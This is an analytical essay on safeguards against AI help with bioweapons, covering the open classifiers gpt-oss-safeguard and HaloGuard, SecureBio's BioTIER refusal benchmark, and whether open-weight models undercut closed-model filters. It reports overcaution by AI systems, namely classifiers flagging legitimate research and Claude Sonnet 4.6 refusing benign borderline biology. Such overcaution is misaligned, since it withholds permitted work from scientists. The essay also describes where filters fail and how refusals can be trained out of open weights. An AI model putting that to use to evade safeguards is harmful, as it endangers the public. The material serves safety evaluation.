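OpenAI reports no result for CBRN content alone, and it trained gpt-oss-safeguard from its general gpt-oss models without adding any biological data.

Open classifiers performed poorly in a small outside test in biology. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a post by the biology software company LatchBio, tested six of them on 73 research tasks, some legitimate and some with a concealed hazard. With a short biosecurity policy, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about a quarter of the hazardous tasks and slightly more than a quarter of the legitimate ones, so its flags didn't help distinguish between them. The classifier that caught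 the most hazards also refused more than half of the legitimate tasks.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. On hazardous tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard typically reasoned more than twice as long when it was right as when it was wrong, but on legitimate tasks it reasoned longer when it was wrong. Sometimes its reasoning identified legitimate work as defensive, then went on to justify flagging it.

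The test was hard because the tasks came with data files, such as genetic sequences, that the classifiers had no tools to analyse, and because the policy was only a few sentences long. A detailed taxonomy written by specialists might have produced much better results, but LatchBio's finding shows that a general model with a brief instruction to look for biological threats cannot replace such a taxonomy.

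### HaloGuard: an open version of the constitutional method

HaloGuard 1.0, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, instead learns its rules from examples. Of the 46 files in its constitution, 29 describe harmful subjects and the harmless requests closest to them, and 17 cover ordinary topics such as cooking and programming. Language models used these files to generate about 1.26 million training and test records in 46 languages. Of these records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden subject, and 17% are everyday requests.

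The resulting classifiers are small, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Training the smaller one took eight hours on two high-end Nvidia processors, so the main expense is evidently the data. The developers kept each harmful prompt, its harmless twin and all their translations together in either the training set or the test set, so that a model couldn't do well on a test prompt because it had trained on the twin.

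HaloGuard's developers used seven public collections of safety prompts for their published comparison. The smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 of 90.9%, ahead of 87.0% for the best rival open classifier, though some rivals are many times larger. It caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. This lead probably overstates the model's advantage somewhat. The developers excluded the collections' test portions from their data, but they used the training portions of several as style models and hard examples, so the test prompts were similar in kind to material they had already used.

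*HaloGuard 1.0* reports two conflicting sets of error rates for its larger model. The abstract and one table give a false-positive rate of 3.5% and a miss rate of 9.6% on harmful prompts, while another table gives 4.7% and 7.7%. The extra size mainly reduced false positives if the first set is correct, and mainly reduced misses if the second is.

The developers also argue that many of the apparent errors were mistakes in the public labels. They reviewed 1,420 failures against their own constitution and decided the model was right in 731. Correcting these labels cuts the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the examples are convincing, such as a request for a joke about men that annotators had marked as harmful. But the developers were judging their own model by their own rules, and they reviewed only its failures. Wrong labels that agreed with the model still counted as successes,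 so the corrected rate is probably too low.

The false-positive rate also varied widely with the test. In a multilingual evaluation, the smaller model wrongly flagged 22% of harmless English prompts, compared with 4.3% in the main comparison. It flagged 69% of harmless prompts in the Indian-language group and 63% in the Southeast Asian group, so a company using the classifier in Thailand would see far more false positives than the 4.3% figure suggests. The developers attribute the high rates in those two groups to limited training data.

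Even a 4.3% false-positive rate is too high for automatic blocking. In the earlier invented example of one million conversations, ten of them concerning, HaloGuard would flag about nine of the ten along with 43,000 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify than these test prompts, so there would probably be fewer false positives in practice. Still, Anthropic's production-grade system refuses about 0.05% of all traffic, so HaloGuard seems better suited to choosing which requests a second model should examine.

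Only three of HaloGuard's 29 harmful files cover chemical, biological, and radiological and nuclear weapons. They belong to the strictest of four risk levels, which deliberately treats only a narrow range of requests around the forbidden subject as harmless. The technical report mentions no CBRN specialist who wrote or checked these rules, and it gives no separate result for them. A search-based check confirmed that the laws, cases and datasets named in the harmless examples were real, but it didn't test whether the rules correctly separate a chemist's question from a weapon maker's.

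HaloGuard therefore shows that a small team can reproduce the general method openly. We don't yet know how good its CBRN rules are. Because the weights are public, a group with the right expertise could test the rules without Astroware's permission, which nobody can do with Anthropic's classifiers.

### 542 prompts written by specialists

SecureBio's BioTIER is a test that supplies much of the expertise HaloGuard lacks. Fifteen specialists with doctorates in virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields wrote all 542 prompts by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*). Each prompt needed unanimous approval over three rounds of expert review. The team then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and specialists wrote more prompts to fill them. The prompts differ in length, tone and technical level, and some deliberately name no organism, so that a system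 can't do well by reacting to alarming words.

SecureBio developed the underlying taxonomy with several partners, including the research organisation RAND. It has three levels.

| Level | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Refuse everyone, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the general public but answer verified scientists |
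| Related biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

This is close to OpenAI's taxonomy for its own monitor. Of the 398 prompts that a public model should refuse, SecureBio would want it to answer more than a third for a verified researcher.

Each model received every prompt ten times. A request blocked by the company's software counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply that gave the answer with a warning did not count as a refusal, but one that gave only general background did. The three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

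Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. An open-weight model refused the smallest share of dangerous prompts, 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest, 96.4%. Grading errors could not explain a gap that large. Most models answered over 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 76.3%.

Sonnet 4.6 refused the equivalent of about 34 of the 144 benign prompts, and most of the refusals were among the 60 that deliberately come close to a dangerous subject while staying safe. If all of them had come from those 60, it would have refused more than half of the borderline questions and no ordinary biology. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that it refuses a quarter of all biology questions. A student would hardly notice these refusals, but someone who works on biosecurity policy or disease surveillance would.

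Refusals of dangerous prompts also vary by topic. A single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Marshall and colleagues sensibly withhold the theme's name because it would reveal where the safeguards are weakest. They treat the theme as a blind spot, but since nearly every developer allows it, some may have considered the topic and decided that their models could answer these prompts. Outsiders can't tell whether this was an oversight or a deliberate choice without knowing the theme, but developers can, because SecureBio gives them access to the test.

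BioTIER's benign prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, which more often ask for practical detail. A system could therefore score fairly well by refusing long, practical questions, whatever their subject. *RefusalBench* controls for this better with its matched sets of protein-design prompts, although it covers a much narrower field. BioTIER's prompts are also all single messages in English, with no jailbreaks, so a high score doesn't measure how well a system resists a determined attacker.

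Funding came from two philanthropic organisations and several AI firms, which helped to cover development costs. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no part in writing the prompts or the paper. SecureBio shares the full set of prompts only on request, so outsiders can read the scores but can't freely check the prompts.

### Systems, not classifiers

BioTIER scores the response the user receives, which may reflect the model's own training, a classifier on its input, a classifier on its output, or all three. The score alone therefore can't show whether a classifier worked or failed, or whether there was one.

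Comparing two Anthropic models still gives a rough idea of what classifiers contribute. Claude Opus 4, which launched with the constitutional classifiers, refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation but launched without them, refused 28.1%. The models also differ in size, so the classifiers don't account for the whole gap, but they probably explain most of it.

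The software around a model can also change even if the model's name stays the same. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models on July 2, 2026, with the same prompts and grading they had used a few weeks earlier.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | Dangerous prompts refused, July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
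| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

None of Gemini's refusals in the first run came from a filter in Google's software, but almost all of them did in July. Google had apparently added a filter, which raised the refusal rate by 28 points while the model's answers to benign prompts hardly changed. This is some of the best public evidence that a separate safeguard can catch many more dangerous requests without blocking much harmless science, at least on this test. The falls for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 show that a score from May could be badly wrong by July.

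For open-weight models, BioTIER usually measures the model alone. A company that hosts such a model can put a classifier such as HaloGuard in front of it, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier.

### The open-weight objection

In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts. The paper concludes that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, so the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

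Newer results have changed the 47.1% figure but not the overall pattern. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER scores for 13 open models as of November. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts, Reflection's Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten each refused 35.9% or less.

These figures aren't directly comparable with SecureBio's. gpt-oss-120b scored 14 points higher in Reflection's test than in SecureBio's, and Reflection used different graders, including gpt-oss-120b itself. If the other scores were too high by the same amount, Beam would have refused about half of the prompts and Muse Glimmer about 63%, so at least one open model probably refuses well over half. But the more cautious open models aren't necessarily the ones an attacker would want. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Beam ranked 11th of 12 open-weight models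 on a general index of capability.

The permissive models can answer many biology questions correctly. In Reflection's tests, all 13 open models scored between 48.3% and 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, above the 31% that SecureBio gives as a reference for human experts.

The objection also affects how much blocking a company can justify. The earlier calculation for Fable 5 counted only the harm its answer would do beyond what the fallback model's answer would do. An attacker can use other models, so the fairer comparison is with the best model that would answer. Where a free model already gives equally good help, blocking protects nobody and still hinders scientists.

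One reply is that answering a dangerous prompt doesn't necessarily give the user useful help. The most permissive model in SecureBio's study answered 95% of the dangerous prompts, but the graders checked only whether it gave the kind of information requested, not whether the information was correct. Marshall and colleagues therefore call their scores an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of what someone could do with it. They also cite a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage at laboratory tasks, though the models may have helped with individual steps.

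Reflection ran a small experiment in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, one of the most capable open models. A specialist graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. It had no group working without AI, and one of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored 56 when most scored nothing. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to more than 40%, and for a weapon of this kind, the rare person who succeeds matters far more than the average. But nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so even the score of 56 may not mean much in practice.

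Another reply is that even a four-month delay is useful. The strongest closed models are the first to gain any new dangerous ability, and a classifier keeps that ability from most attackers until open models catch up. If each new ability reaches the public four months later, defenders always have some time to prepare. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a company that releases open models itself, makes a related case for letting defenders use powerful models before everyone else. The delay helps a lot in cybersecurity, where a software company can fix a flaw within days. It helps much less in biology, because four months is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine. The four-month estimate also describes general capability, and the lag in weapons-related biology could be longer or shorter.

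The company running a closed system can also investigate and close suspicious accounts, an advantage that BioTIER doesn't measure. Nobody sees what people ask a model running on their own computers, so a classifier that only drives attackers to open models also makes them harder to monitor, although they may have to settle for a weaker model.

Teaching open models to refuse more would raise their BioTIER scores but wouldn't stop a capable attacker. Thinking Machines acknowledges that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Before releasing its Inkling models, the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they were no more dangerous than open models already available. In 2025, OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss-120b and concluded that, even after training meant to bring out its most dangerous abilities, the model fell short of OpenAI's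 "High" level for biology.

This way of testing is better than counting refusals because it assumes the safeguards are gone. But Thinking Machines and Reflection judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond existing open models. Each new model can pass by being only slightly more capable than the last, while the total risk from open models keeps growing. A fixed limit like OpenAI's "High" level doesn't have this problem, as long as the developer holds to it.

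The most promising long-term answer may be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology depends on particular experimental findings that a model has to read somewhere, so removing the right documents from its training data could leave a lasting gap in its knowledge. Early experiments lowered scores on tests of harmful knowledge without damaging unrelated abilities. Nobody knows yet whether a model that reasons well enough could work out the missing facts, or whether an attacker could supply the documents.

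Marshall and colleagues recommend this kind of filtering for their highest-risk level, which covers so little knowledge that few scientists would miss it. Their middle level is harder because a developer that publishes its weights has to make the same choice for everyone. A company that keeps its weights private can leave dual-use knowledge in its model and unlock it for a verified virologist.
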